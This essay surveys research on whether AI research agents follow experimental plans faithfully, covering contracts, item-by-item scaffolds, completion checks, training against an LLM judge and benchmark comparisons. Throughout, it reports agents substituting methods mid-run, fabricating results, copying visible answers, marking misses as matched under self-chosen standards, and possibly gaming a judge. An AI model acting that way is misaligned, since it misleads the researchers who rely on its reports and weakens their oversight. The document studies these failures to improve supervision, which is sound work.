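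## What keeps an agent closer to the plan?

It is hard to check whether an agent followed a vague plan. People can disagree about what "train on the whole dataset" requires, but they can compare "make 1,875 updates on these 20,000 examples" with a log in a few seconds. Researchers have tried writing plans as explicit constraints, giving the agent one item at a time, refusing to accept work without evidence, and training agents to replicate papers well. There is little evidence of how much each measure helps.

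### Writing the plan as constraints

For each paper, the ABE-Ralph system of Yu and colleagues works from a contract, a structured text file with a named field for each requirement. The contract has three kinds of constraint:

- Structural constraints list the components that the code must contain, such as the decoder in U-Net.
- Procedural constraints set limits on the protocol, such as a minimum number of training examples.
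- Evaluative constraints name the metrics, state whether higher or lower is better, and give the conclusion to test.

When something breaks, the contract tells the agent what it can change. In the earlier example of a memory error, it may process fewer images at once but may not reduce their resolution. Suppose the plan calls for 32 images per update and only eight fit in memory. The agent can process four groups of eight, calculate a gradient g (the direction in which to adjust the network) for each group, and average them before updating:

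g = (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄) / 4

For most networks, this gives the same update as processing all 32 images together, apart from rounding. Networks with batch normalization are an exception because they rescale their values using statistics from the images they process together. The agent should therefore report even this change.

Yu and colleagues print the contract for DPR, a method that finds passages likely to answer a question. The contract lists two datasets, a keyword-based baseline and three metrics. One metric is the share of questions with a suitable passage in the top 20, which is expected to be 78%, though anything from 73% to 80% is acceptable. The reproduction fails if the baseline does as well as DPR.

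This contract still has two gaps. It permits fewer training epochs without setting a minimum, so an agent that trained for one epoch would comply. It also lists no required components, so the program that searches the code for them has nothing to check. GPT-4.1 wrote the contract, and a human would need to fix both gaps before using it as a plan.

Yu and colleagues also gave Claude Code the same information in a prompt. Claude Code scored 51.0 out of 100 on a combined measure of design, reliability, rigor and completeness, compared with 58.8 for ABE-Ralph. On a separate measure of alignment with the original method, Claude Code scored 78 and ABE-Ralph scored 90. ABE-Ralph's advantage apparently comes from more than the text of the contract, but the staged workflow or the repeated rounds of correction could explain it instead of the checks. ABE-Ralph's agents still departed from the method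 in 17 of 30 runs.

Yu and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Version | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 44.2 | |
| Without the numerical check | 43.5 | −0.7 |
| Without the structural check | 42.6 | −1.6 |
| Without the semantic check | 38.7 | −5.5 |

The semantic check assesses whether the code, logs and conclusions make sense as a test of the paper's claims. This check plausibly matters most, since an agent can produce a good number with the wrong method. But the benchmark has only 30 papers, and Yu and colleagues don't state how many runs each average covers, so a difference of 0.7 could easily be due to chance. The full system scored 44.2 here and 58.8 in the main comparison, so the two sets of runs evidently differed.

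The test also removed instructions from the agent's prompts, not the checks themselves. In the version "without the semantic check", for example, the agent was no longer told to audit its work in depth and look for root causes. The result is therefore weak evidence that such instructions help, and it doesn't show what an independent check would add.

### One item at a time

An agent with a long list of experiments may rush through them or stop early. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, describe an AI-scientist system that tries to prevent this by letting the scaffold, and not the agent, control the list:

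1. A planning agent turns the research proposal into ordered items. The software setup comes first, then the baselines and the main experiments. The system next decides whether the results justify further analysis. A program checks the plan's format and order.
2. The scaffold gives the experiment agent one item, with a summary of the results so far.
3. The agent writes an execution plan for that item. A separate reviewing agent compares it with the original proposal and asks for revisions until it can approve the plan.
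4. The agent carries out the approved work.
5. The agent assesses its own work, and a program checks that the required outputs are complete.

FARS should help most with omissions. In the SimCLR reproduction, the agent queued the baselines but never ran them. Under FARS, the baselines would be separate items, and missing outputs should keep the agent from marking them as finished. The review in step 3 can also catch a wrong dataset or optimizer before the agent spends hours of computing time.

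The review is less useful against departures that begin during a run. In RECLAIM, the Muse Spark agent first tried the paper's update rule, then switched to an ordinary optimizer after a poor result. Its original plan would probably have passed the review, and the final program would then have found a complete set of outputs, even though they came from the wrong method. Comparing the work with the proposal again after the run could catch this kind of substitution.

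Tang and colleagues did not measure the benefit of any of these steps, because they did not compare FARS with a version that lacked them. FARS wrote 166 papers in 417 hours, for about $1,120 each. Fifty-five expert volunteers wrote 282 reviews of 140 of these papers, and they could inspect the code, logs and raw outputs.

Reviewers described at least one integrity problem in the text of 44% of the reviews, a broad category that includes unfair comparisons and contradictory numbers as well as invented results. They recorded a formal violation in 17% of reviews, affecting 28% of the papers. Invented or misdescribed methods and baselines came up in 22 reviews, and fabricated results in 21.

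FABSCORE found mismatches in only 10% of FARS papers, while human reviewers found serious problems. Both findings can be right because the reviewers also considered citations, reasoning and experimental design. The problems they found occurred even though the work was divided into approved items, so dividing it this way doesn't prevent every serious problem.

### Evidence before completion

Once the agent reports that it has finished, a program can refuse to mark the project complete until the evidence is in place. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, built a workflow that does this. The agent first divides a paper into targets, each of which is a result or claim to reproduce. It works on one target at a time and must record five things for each:

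- the output it produced
- the run that produced the output
- the code, settings and passages of the paper behind that run
- a comparison with the paper's claim
- the place where the result appears in the final report

The program accepts the project only when every target has this evidence, no target is still in progress, and the final report exists. It also compares the agent's output files with those that came with the paper to catch copied figures, but this would miss a figure the agent had cropped or redrawn.

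Hans and Bilionis tried the workflow on four papers about machine learning for physical and dynamical systems, with three runs per paper. GPT-5.4 in Codex completed all 12 runs and marked all 158 targets as matched. The runs took between 1.2 and 13 hours.

The perfect record is less impressive because the agent chose both the targets and the standards for judging whether it had met them. It divided one paper into eight targets in two runs and 25 in the third, where it counted the panels of a figure separately. For another paper, the three runs used the same type of standard for only five of 11 claims. The agent sometimes treated a claim as a number to match and sometimes as a general pattern.

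Hans and Bilionis also checked 39 numerical results against thresholds they had based on the papers, and 37 passed. The other two had errors of 4.8%, against a threshold of 1%, and 16.4%, against a threshold of 10%. The agent had marked both as matched under its own rules. Accuracy varied between successful runs. The error in one coefficient was 7.3% in the first run, 0.14% in the second and 0.014% in the third.

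The study has no runs without the completion check, so it can't show how much the check helped. Each run also included ten follow-up prompts telling the agent to continue if the work was incomplete. Some of the success may be due to pushing the agent to keep working, which also helped o1 in PaperBench's IterativeAgent.

For a new experiment, the human should write the list of targets and the standards for accepting them into the plan. The program that checks whether the work is complete should take its list directly from that plan. Claude Fable 5's check counted "41/41" runs but missed four others, because the agent had built the list from its own launch script, which already omitted them.

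### Training an agent to replicate papers

Another approach is to train the model itself, which contracts and checks leave unchanged. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a model on replication tasks. Their collection, Replica, has 310 tasks from 100 papers. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one results figure removed and has an hour to recreate the figure by running the experiment on a seventh of a graphics card. If the full experiment won't fit within those limits, the agent should run the most faithful smaller version and explain the changes.

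The trained agent, Faraday, uses a fairly small model, Qwen3.6-27B. It plans the research and delegates the programming to GPT-5.5 in Codex.

A language model judges each attempt with a rubric for that task. It can read the agent's log, inspect the code and rerun it. It scores how well the figure matches, how well the results support the claim, how faithfully the experiment implements the method, how well the agent uses its computing budget, and whether the agent follows the rules honestly. The reward is the average of these five scores.

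During training, Faraday makes eight attempts at each task. For each attempt, the training program subtracts the average reward of the other seven:

advantage = reward − average reward of the other seven

If one attempt scores 0.7 and the rest score 0.5, the first has an advantage of 0.2 and each of the others has about −0.03. Training then makes the choices in the better attempt more likely, without ever showing the agent the rubric.

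Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks used in training. It also beat both on 60% of 68 new tasks about scientific uses of AI. Its average score on the new tasks was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

On the training tasks, Faraday did better than Claude by running more thorough experiments, supporting the claim better and producing a figure closer to the paper's. The two were about level on implementing the method and on integrity, so these gains don't show that Faraday follows a method more faithfully.

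In some runs, though, Faraday can keep to a method even when it is hard to carry out. In one task, a network had to learn to produce a rhythmic signal, but training failed. The coding agent tried to set the network's weights by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network instead. A human supervisor would want this correction, but Falck and colleagues picked such examples from the tasks where Faraday had its largest leads.

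Rewriting the prompt helped less. Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite GPT-5.5's prompt 24 times, using the judge's feedback on earlier attempts. The final version warned against specific failures, such as replacing a trained component with a hand-built one, but it barely narrowed the gap between GPT-5.5 and Faraday.

### The risk of training against a judge

An agent trained on a judge's scores learns whatever raises them, which may be faithful work but could also be a convincing write-up or a figure that looks right. Falck and colleagues used the same kind of judge to train Faraday and to score the comparison. If that kind of judge misses certain flaws, Faraday could exploit this, and the problem wouldn't show in its higher score.

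To test the judge, 19 experts ranked attempts at ten tasks. Kendall's τ measured agreement, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. If there are no ties, two rankings agree on the order of a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs.

| Comparison | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and human | 0.19 | about 60% |
| Two humans | 0.30 | 65% |
| The judge on two occasions | 0.66 | 83% |

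The judge is therefore much more consistent with itself than with people. Falck and colleagues made the test hard by choosing tasks on which this judge disagreed with a simpler one. Agreement may be higher on ordinary tasks, but they did not measure it.

In a second test, experts compared attempts at tasks where the judge had given Faraday a clear lead. They ranked Faraday first in 29 of 41 cases, compared with about 14 expected by chance. This is good evidence that large leads are often real, but it doesn't show whether people would prefer Faraday on an average task.

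Replica also doesn't teach an agent when to ask for help. Its instructions tell the agent to make reasonable decisions and not to return for clarification. That suits a test where nobody is available to answer, but someone who has approved a plan may want the agent to stop when it reaches a gap in the plan. Training an agent to do that would need tasks that reward asking a necessary question more than guessing well.

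### Habits of successful RECLAIM runs

The successful runs in RECLAIM suggest some simpler measures. Agents used the authors' own script in 58 of the 73. Judging by the success rates, about 60 of the 73 were on papers with released code, so nearly all the successful agents that had a script used it. They didn't have to, because Salunkhe and colleagues gave credit for any faithful route to the result.

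Using the script may not have caused the success, since many failed runs may have used it too. Still, an existing script leaves the agent fewer choices to get wrong. For a new experiment, a human can supply tested code for the parts that won't change, especially the evaluation.

A plan can also require the agent to disclose every patch, as the successful agents did, and to check what it builds against a known number. Skipping that check was the most common mistake in RECLAIM. A new experiment has no published result to match, but it often includes something with a known value, such as an existing model's accuracy. Reproducing that value can reveal a data or evaluation error before the main experiment begins.

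### A one-page plan

The following plan applies these measures to a small, hypothetical fine-tuning experiment. A company has a model that sorts support messages into 12 categories. The company wants to know whether it can hide customers' names and account numbers without making the model less accurate.

Fixed:

- Model: the saved version of a pretrained model with 300 million parameters.
- Data: 20,000 messages for training, 2,000 for validation and 4,000 for testing, in the supplied split.
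- Comparison: original messages against messages with placeholders for names and account numbers, in both training and testing. Everything else stays the same.
- Training: three epochs, 32 messages per update, a learning rate of 0.00002 and up to 256 tokens per message. Use the final weights.
- Runs: five random seeds for each version, ten runs in all.
- Measurement: test accuracy, from the supplied evaluation script.

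The agent may change:

- How many messages it processes at once, if each update still uses 32.
- File paths, software versions and the order of the runs.
- The size of trial runs, up to 100 training messages. Trial results stay out of the final table.

Before the main runs, the agent must:

- Evaluate the company's current model on the validation set. The known accuracy is 88.4%, and the result must be within 0.1 points.

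The agent must report:

- All ten accuracies, with the command, log and number of updates for each run.
- The difference between the two versions for each seed, with the average and a 95% interval.
- Twenty training messages from each version, exactly as the model received them.
- Every change, including permitted ones, and every failed or repeated run.

The agent must stop and ask if:

- It can't follow a fixed item, or the item has more than one reasonable meaning.
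- The model or data is missing or differs from the saved version.
- The check on the current model fails.
- The same error remains after three attempts to fix it.
- The ten runs would take more than 12 hours of computing time.

The work is complete when a program that the human has written from this plan finds ten full logs and ten matching results.

Each run should make 20,000 / 32 × 3 = 1,875 updates, so a shortened run will be easy to spot. The human can catch misreadings from the sample messages, without reading the code. For example, the messages would show if a faulty setting left the names in both versions, as the "False" option did in the TTPL run.

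Using the same five seeds for both versions also lets the human separate the effect from some of the random variation. Suppose accuracy changes by −0.4, −0.9, −0.2, −0.7 and −0.3 points when the agent hides the names. The average change is −0.5 points and the standard deviation is 0.29, so the 95% interval is −0.5 ± 2.78 × 0.29 / √5, or about −0.9 to −0.1. Hiding the names therefore seems to lower accuracy slightly, though this interval doesn't account for the chance that another set of test messages would change the result.

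If the graphics card runs out of memory, the agent can process the messages in four groups of eight without asking. Cutting the length limit from 256 tokens to 128 would also solve the problem, but it would remove the end of longer messages, so the agent has to ask first.

A poor result may tempt the agent more strongly to depart from the plan. If accuracy drops by five points without the names, the agent might suspect that the learning rate no longer suits the data. Changing the rate for that version alone would make the comparison unfair. The agent should finish the ten planned runs, report the drop, and suggest a second experiment that tunes the learning rate equally for both versions.

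## Does reproducing a published paper predict following a new plan?

Nobody has tried having agents carry out the plan of the company with the support messages. Scores on PaperBench or RECLAIM can help the company predict how well they would do only if agents that reproduce papers faithfully also follow new plans faithfully. Ye and colleagues openly make this assumption, and measure replication because they consider it "likely predictive" of an agent's reliability in real research.

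It is reasonable to expect that an agent that can reproduce a published paper can also follow a new plan, since both tasks involve reading a method, writing code for it and running it. Skill at rerunning finished code also seems to carry over to new fields, as Nadgir and colleagues found with their second set of CORE-Bench tasks. But a published paper differs from a new plan in several ways. Some of these differences make agents look more faithful than they would be on new work, and others make them look less faithful.

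### When the agent already knows the paper

The model may have seen a published paper in training, along with its code and other people's versions of its method. *Autonomous Research Agents* argues that this contamination affects reproduction and discovery benchmarks most, because their answers come from published papers. The same survey warns that an agent with web access can also find the answer during the test, even if the benchmark was originally uncontaminated.

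Ye and colleagues tested for contamination by taking away the agents' tools for running code and making them guess every value. The models guessed right between 1.8% and 8.3% of the time, and the team concluded that leakage was not a concern. That conclusion may be too relaxed for some models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which guessed about 8% of the answers correctly and scored only 19% with all its tools. But it might have computed many of those answers correctly anyway, so the effect of leakage on its score could be much smaller than these figures suggest.

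*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a similar test. The model received a paper's reference and main claim, but no data, and had to state the effect size. The researchers flagged a study as possibly contaminated if the model's answer was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published value, and they found their results largely robust.

Both tests detect a remembered number, but a remembered method matters more for fidelity. If a paper uses the standard version of U-Net and the agent writes that version from memory, the code will match the paper even if the agent barely read the methods section. A new plan may call for an unusual version, which requires the agent to follow the text instead of writing the version it remembers. Trehan and Chopra's agent failed at this when it kept installing an outdated version of Hanabi.

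Benchmark makers could test for this with little effort by changing one setting in the paper's text, such as the order of two layers, and checking which version the agent builds.

### The two uses of a published number

A published number gives the agent a target and a stopping point. In Hans and Bilionis's workflow, the follow-up prompts instructed the agent to continue until every target matched the paper. If the paper omitted a detail, the agent had to treat its own choice as a hypothesis, test it and record the evidence. The published result makes such tests much easier. If one way of preparing the data gives an error of 30% and another gives the published 2%, the authors probably used the second.

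An honest agent can also use the paper's reported result to find its own bugs. Suppose a paper reports 84% accuracy and the agent gets 71%. The agent investigates, finds that it scaled the test images differently from the training images, and gets 83.6% after fixing this. In a new experiment, 71% might have looked like an ordinary result, and the human might have concluded that the method was weak.

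A careless agent can adjust its settings until the number appears. Suppose its code contains a serious mistake, but each new combination of settings has a 10% chance of landing within tolerance. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 15 succeeds is:

1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.79

If the agent reports only the successful attempt, the result looks like a reproduction. Hans and Bilionis require the agent to record its standard for a match before it judges the output. This stops it from loosening the standard after a miss, but it could still keep changing the settings until the output matches. They also acknowledge that a match doesn't prove the agent's implementation is the only one consistent with the paper.

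An agent running a new experiment has no published result to check its work against or aim for. This clearly hurts accuracy, but having no target may help the agent stay faithful to the plan. When Ye and colleagues left the answers visible, agents often copied them after several failed attempts at the calculation. With no number to copy, some of those agents might have reported the failure. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* had no published result to match, and they dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

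An agent with no published result to match may still be tempted to depart from the plan. In RECLAIM, the Muse Spark agent abandoned the paper's update rule when the rule's accuracy was close to chance, which the agent would have noticed without a target. A plan may also state the result its author hopes for, which can influence an agent much as a published number does. The agent may look hard for bugs when the result contradicts the hypothesis and stop looking as soon as the result supports it.

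A new method also might not work. An agent has good reason to suspect its own code when a reproduction fails badly, but when a new method fails, the failure may be the correct finding. An agent that keeps repairing the method may end up testing a different one.

### FIRE-Bench: no method and no answer

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, February 2026) has 30 main tasks taken from papers about the behaviour of language models. The agent receives a research question, the datasets and the evaluation criteria, but not the paper's experimental design or finding, so it has to design and run its own experiment.

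One task is to measure how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. In the published results, accuracy is highest when the information is near the beginning or end and lowest when it is in the middle.

A language model splits the agent's conclusion and the published finding into separate claims and compares them. The table shows the agents' average F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

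| Agent | F1 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 41.9 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 37.9 |
| OpenHands, o4-mini | 31.9 |

Most of these runs date from August 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents, but the pattern across tasks is more useful. Agents did best when the procedure was fairly obvious from the question, with a top score of 91.7 on the task about long texts, and worst when they had to design a controlled comparison. A good plan supplies that comparison, so agents following one could do better than these averages suggest.

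The team also checked for contamination by comparing scores on papers from before and after each model's training data ended. Scores were not consistently higher on older papers. GPT-5 scored 44.5 on older papers and 23.1 on newer ones for tasks of medium difficulty, but 22.6 and 31.0 for hard tasks. Each group contained between one and eight tasks, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

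### Can an agent deviate from a method it never saw?

Wang, Bai and colleagues traced each wrong or missing claim to one of four stages: planning, implementation, execution or drawing conclusions. Most errors came from planning and drawing conclusions. One of the planning errors is "Method Deviation", meaning the agent's method differed from the original study's. But the agent had never seen that method, so the difference isn't evidence that it failed to follow instructions.

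In one case the label does identify a real flaw. The original study tested whether a patient's race affects a model's medical predictions by removing all signs of race from the clinical notes, adding back a single race label, and comparing the predictions. The agents added the race label to notes that still contained other hints about race, so they couldn't isolate its effect. Claude Code and one version of OpenHands scored zero. A reviewer could have objected to the agents' design without knowing the original study.

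A different method can also be sound. The team responds that plausible alternative conclusions made up only 4.5% to 10.9% of the agents' wrong claims. But that figure concerns conclusions, and a good experiment that reached the opposite result would presumably count as "contradictory", the largest category for three of the four agents. The team also traced only the claims that failed to match, so the counts leave out cases where an agent used a different method and still reached the published finding. The error counts are therefore a reasonable guide to why agents missed the findings, but they don't measure fidelity.

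### A plan can be more complete than a paper

Reproduction tests may also underestimate how well agents would do on new work, because a plan's author can supply details that papers leave out. Liu, Pei and colleagues, who counted the missing details in PaperBench papers, tested how much a fuller description helps. Two Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents worked on 150 tasks from 15 papers. One had the paper and its original code, and the other had a structured package of claims, settings and code. The researchers masked the expected numbers in the prompts, but the agents could still have found them in the paper or in the package's record of results.

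The package raised the success rate from 57.4% to 64.4%. The gain was 8.5 points on hard tasks and 4.9 on easy ones, which makes sense if hard tasks depend more on details that papers omit. But the researchers had compiled the package partly from PaperBench's grading rubrics, so it contained some of the details the judge would check. Even with that advantage, the package added only seven points, so missing detail probably explains just part of why agents fail.

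An author can also answer questions, which few benchmarks allow. *RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested something similar to following a new plan, using 12 tasks that extend published research to investigate a new hypothesis. Experts wrote the instructions, and a program ran the agents' code to check whether it met the success criteria. The best of 12 agents succeeded about 33% of the time, and the best result with extra hints from humans was below 44%.

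RExBench is close to a test of following a new plan, because the agent works from written instructions and has no published solution to remember. But its hints are a poor substitute for a conversation, since the agent can't choose what to ask. The success rate also doesn't show whether a failed attempt departed from the instructions or followed them but had a bug.

### Tasks from unfinished projects

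*ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 75 tasks from researchers' own projects. The agent receives a real request, a summary of earlier decisions that still apply, and the project folder as it stood at the time, including outdated files and failed attempts. A language model checks about 16 yes-or-no requirements per task and accepts any valid solution.

In November 2026, GPT-6.1-Sol met every requirement in 66.2% of ARE-bench tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 56.9%. Qwen3.8-Max, which scored 93.0% on PaperBench Code-Dev, did so in 37.8%. Much of that difference comes from the scoring. Code-Dev gives partial credit, and with partial credit Qwen3.8-Max scored 85.5% on ARE-bench. An agent with a 93% chance of meeting each of 16 independent requirements would meet all of them only 0.93¹⁶, or 31%, of the time. The strict score is more relevant for a human who needs the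 whole experiment done correctly.

Reproduction benchmarks are also weak evidence of whether agents respect decisions made earlier in a project. When Lin and colleagues counted only the deliverables in the request and general professional standards, three models each met all the requirements in about 69% of tasks. When they added requirements from earlier decisions and the project's files, the rates fell to 28–40%. Some of the fall is automatic, because a longer list gives an agent more ways to fail. But the gap between DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3 also grew, from less than half a percentage point to more than 11 points.

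In one task, the agent had to repair a program that could no longer train a network. One attempt kept the name of a component called KPConv, which combines information from neighbouring points, but replaced it with code that processed each point separately. A repaired program can train again without fully following the method described in the project's reference paper. Training ran again in two other attempts, but one met all 20 requirements and the other met 16 because it had changed parts of that method.

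### Do the results carry over to safety experiments?

Most of the evidence comes from ordinary machine learning, where researchers can often use a standard dataset and metric. In alignment research, they may have to create the measurement themselves. Suppose a plan tests whether a model deceives people more often when it believes nobody is watching. Someone has to write the scenarios, define deception, and make the two conditions identical except for the belief about being watched. If an agent words one set of prompts more harshly, the comparison can be invalid even though the code runs without errors and the results look plausible.

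*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence. In August, the team compared Mechanist, an agent system for studying what happens inside AI models, with Claude Code and The AI Scientist on 16 papers covering nine topics. Each system received only the claim it had to test, without the paper or its code, so it had the answer but had to design the experiment.

Three human experts scored the reliability of each attempt, including its design, execution, analysis and use of data. The table shows three of the nine topics.

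| Topic | Mechanist | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal analysis | 90.3% | 65.8% |
| Multi-agent safety | 81.9% | 67.2% |
| Safety | 67.4% | 48.2% |

Both systems did much worse on safety than on multimodal analysis, possibly because safety experiments are harder to carry out reliably. However, Claude Code did slightly better on multi-agent safety than on multimodal analysis. The 16 papers cover nine topics, an average of fewer than two per topic, so one difficult paper could account for the low safety scores.

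Mechanist's lead over Claude Code also calls for some caution, because Mechanist's makers ran the comparison and had given it a library of 32 methods from this field. The human experts ranked Mechanist first in all nine topics, but it led in only five under an AI judge. This concern applies less to the difference between topics, because that difference also appears in Claude Code's scores.

In the study's one example of a changed method, an experiment required a technique called Recursive Feature Machines to alter a model's behaviour from the inside, but Claude Code used a different technique. If the claim named Recursive Feature Machines, this was a substitution like those in RECLAIM. If it didn't, Claude Code made a choice that nobody had ruled out, as in FIRE-Bench.

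The same kinds of departure from the plan will probably occur in safety experiments, since the same agents write and run the code, but how often is still unknown. A human may find these departures harder to notice when the plan introduces a new measurement and there is no familiar score to compare it with.

### A study that would settle the question

The tests so far differ in whether the agent receives the method and whether it receives the answer.

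| | Answer given | Answer withheld or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Method given | PaperBench, RECLAIM | ReplicationBench, RExBench |
| Method not given | Mechanist | FIRE-Bench |

A new plan belongs in the upper right. But ReplicationBench uses published papers, and RExBench checks whether the code meets its success criteria without scoring fidelity separately. A better study would compare how faithfully the same agents follow complete, unpublished plans with how faithfully they follow published papers.

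Researchers could write 60 plans, half for ordinary machine learning and half for safety experiments. They would run each experiment themselves and keep the results private. Each plan would contain six planted difficulties with a correct response agreed in advance, such as these:

| Planted difficulty | Correct response |
|---|---|
| The plan names "the filtered dataset", but the folder has two | Ask which one to use |
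| The specified batch doesn't fit in memory | Process it in smaller groups, keep the update the same, and report the change |
| The plan calls for an old-fashioned optimizer | Use it |
| The specified pretrained model is no longer available | Stop and ask |
| The new method doesn't help | Finish the planned runs and report this |

The memory problem has a known correct solution that departs from the text, so an agent shouldn't lose marks for using it. The old-fashioned optimizer tests whether the agent follows the text or switches to the optimizer it would usually choose.

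Human graders would read the code and logs without seeing the final results, and would give two separate scores:

fidelity = requirements followed / requirements in the plan

disclosure = deviations reported / deviations made

Suppose one agent follows 45 of 50 requirements and reports two of its five deviations. Its fidelity is 90% and its disclosure is 40%. Another follows 40 requirements and reports all ten deviations, so its fidelity is 80% and its disclosure is 100%. A single combined score could hide that the first agent left three deviations for the human to find.

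Some evidence suggests that disclosure affects a supervisor's next instruction. In an experiment from *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), giving a simulated supervisor a fact that an agent had left out of its report changed the next instruction 18.9 percentage points more often than repeating a fact the supervisor already had. The experiment did not measure whether the final work improved.

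To test the effect of a known answer, the researchers could run each agent on every plan three times, once without a target, once with the true result, and once with a false one. If faithful runs reach about 84%, for example, the false target might be 90%. An agent that reports 90% has probably made a mistake or departed from the plan. The researchers could then measure whether the true target improves accuracy and whether the false one makes agents follow the plan less closely.

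Sixty plans with six difficulties each would give 360 tests per condition. That is about enough to detect a rise in mishandled difficulties from 30% to 40% with 80% probability, if the tests are independent. Tests from the same plan may not be independent, so the researchers might need more plans.

Comparing agents would be harder. With eight agents, the correlation between fidelity on papers and fidelity on new plans would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the researchers would need a wide range of agents. They would also need new plans for each later round, because published plans could end up in the next models' training data.
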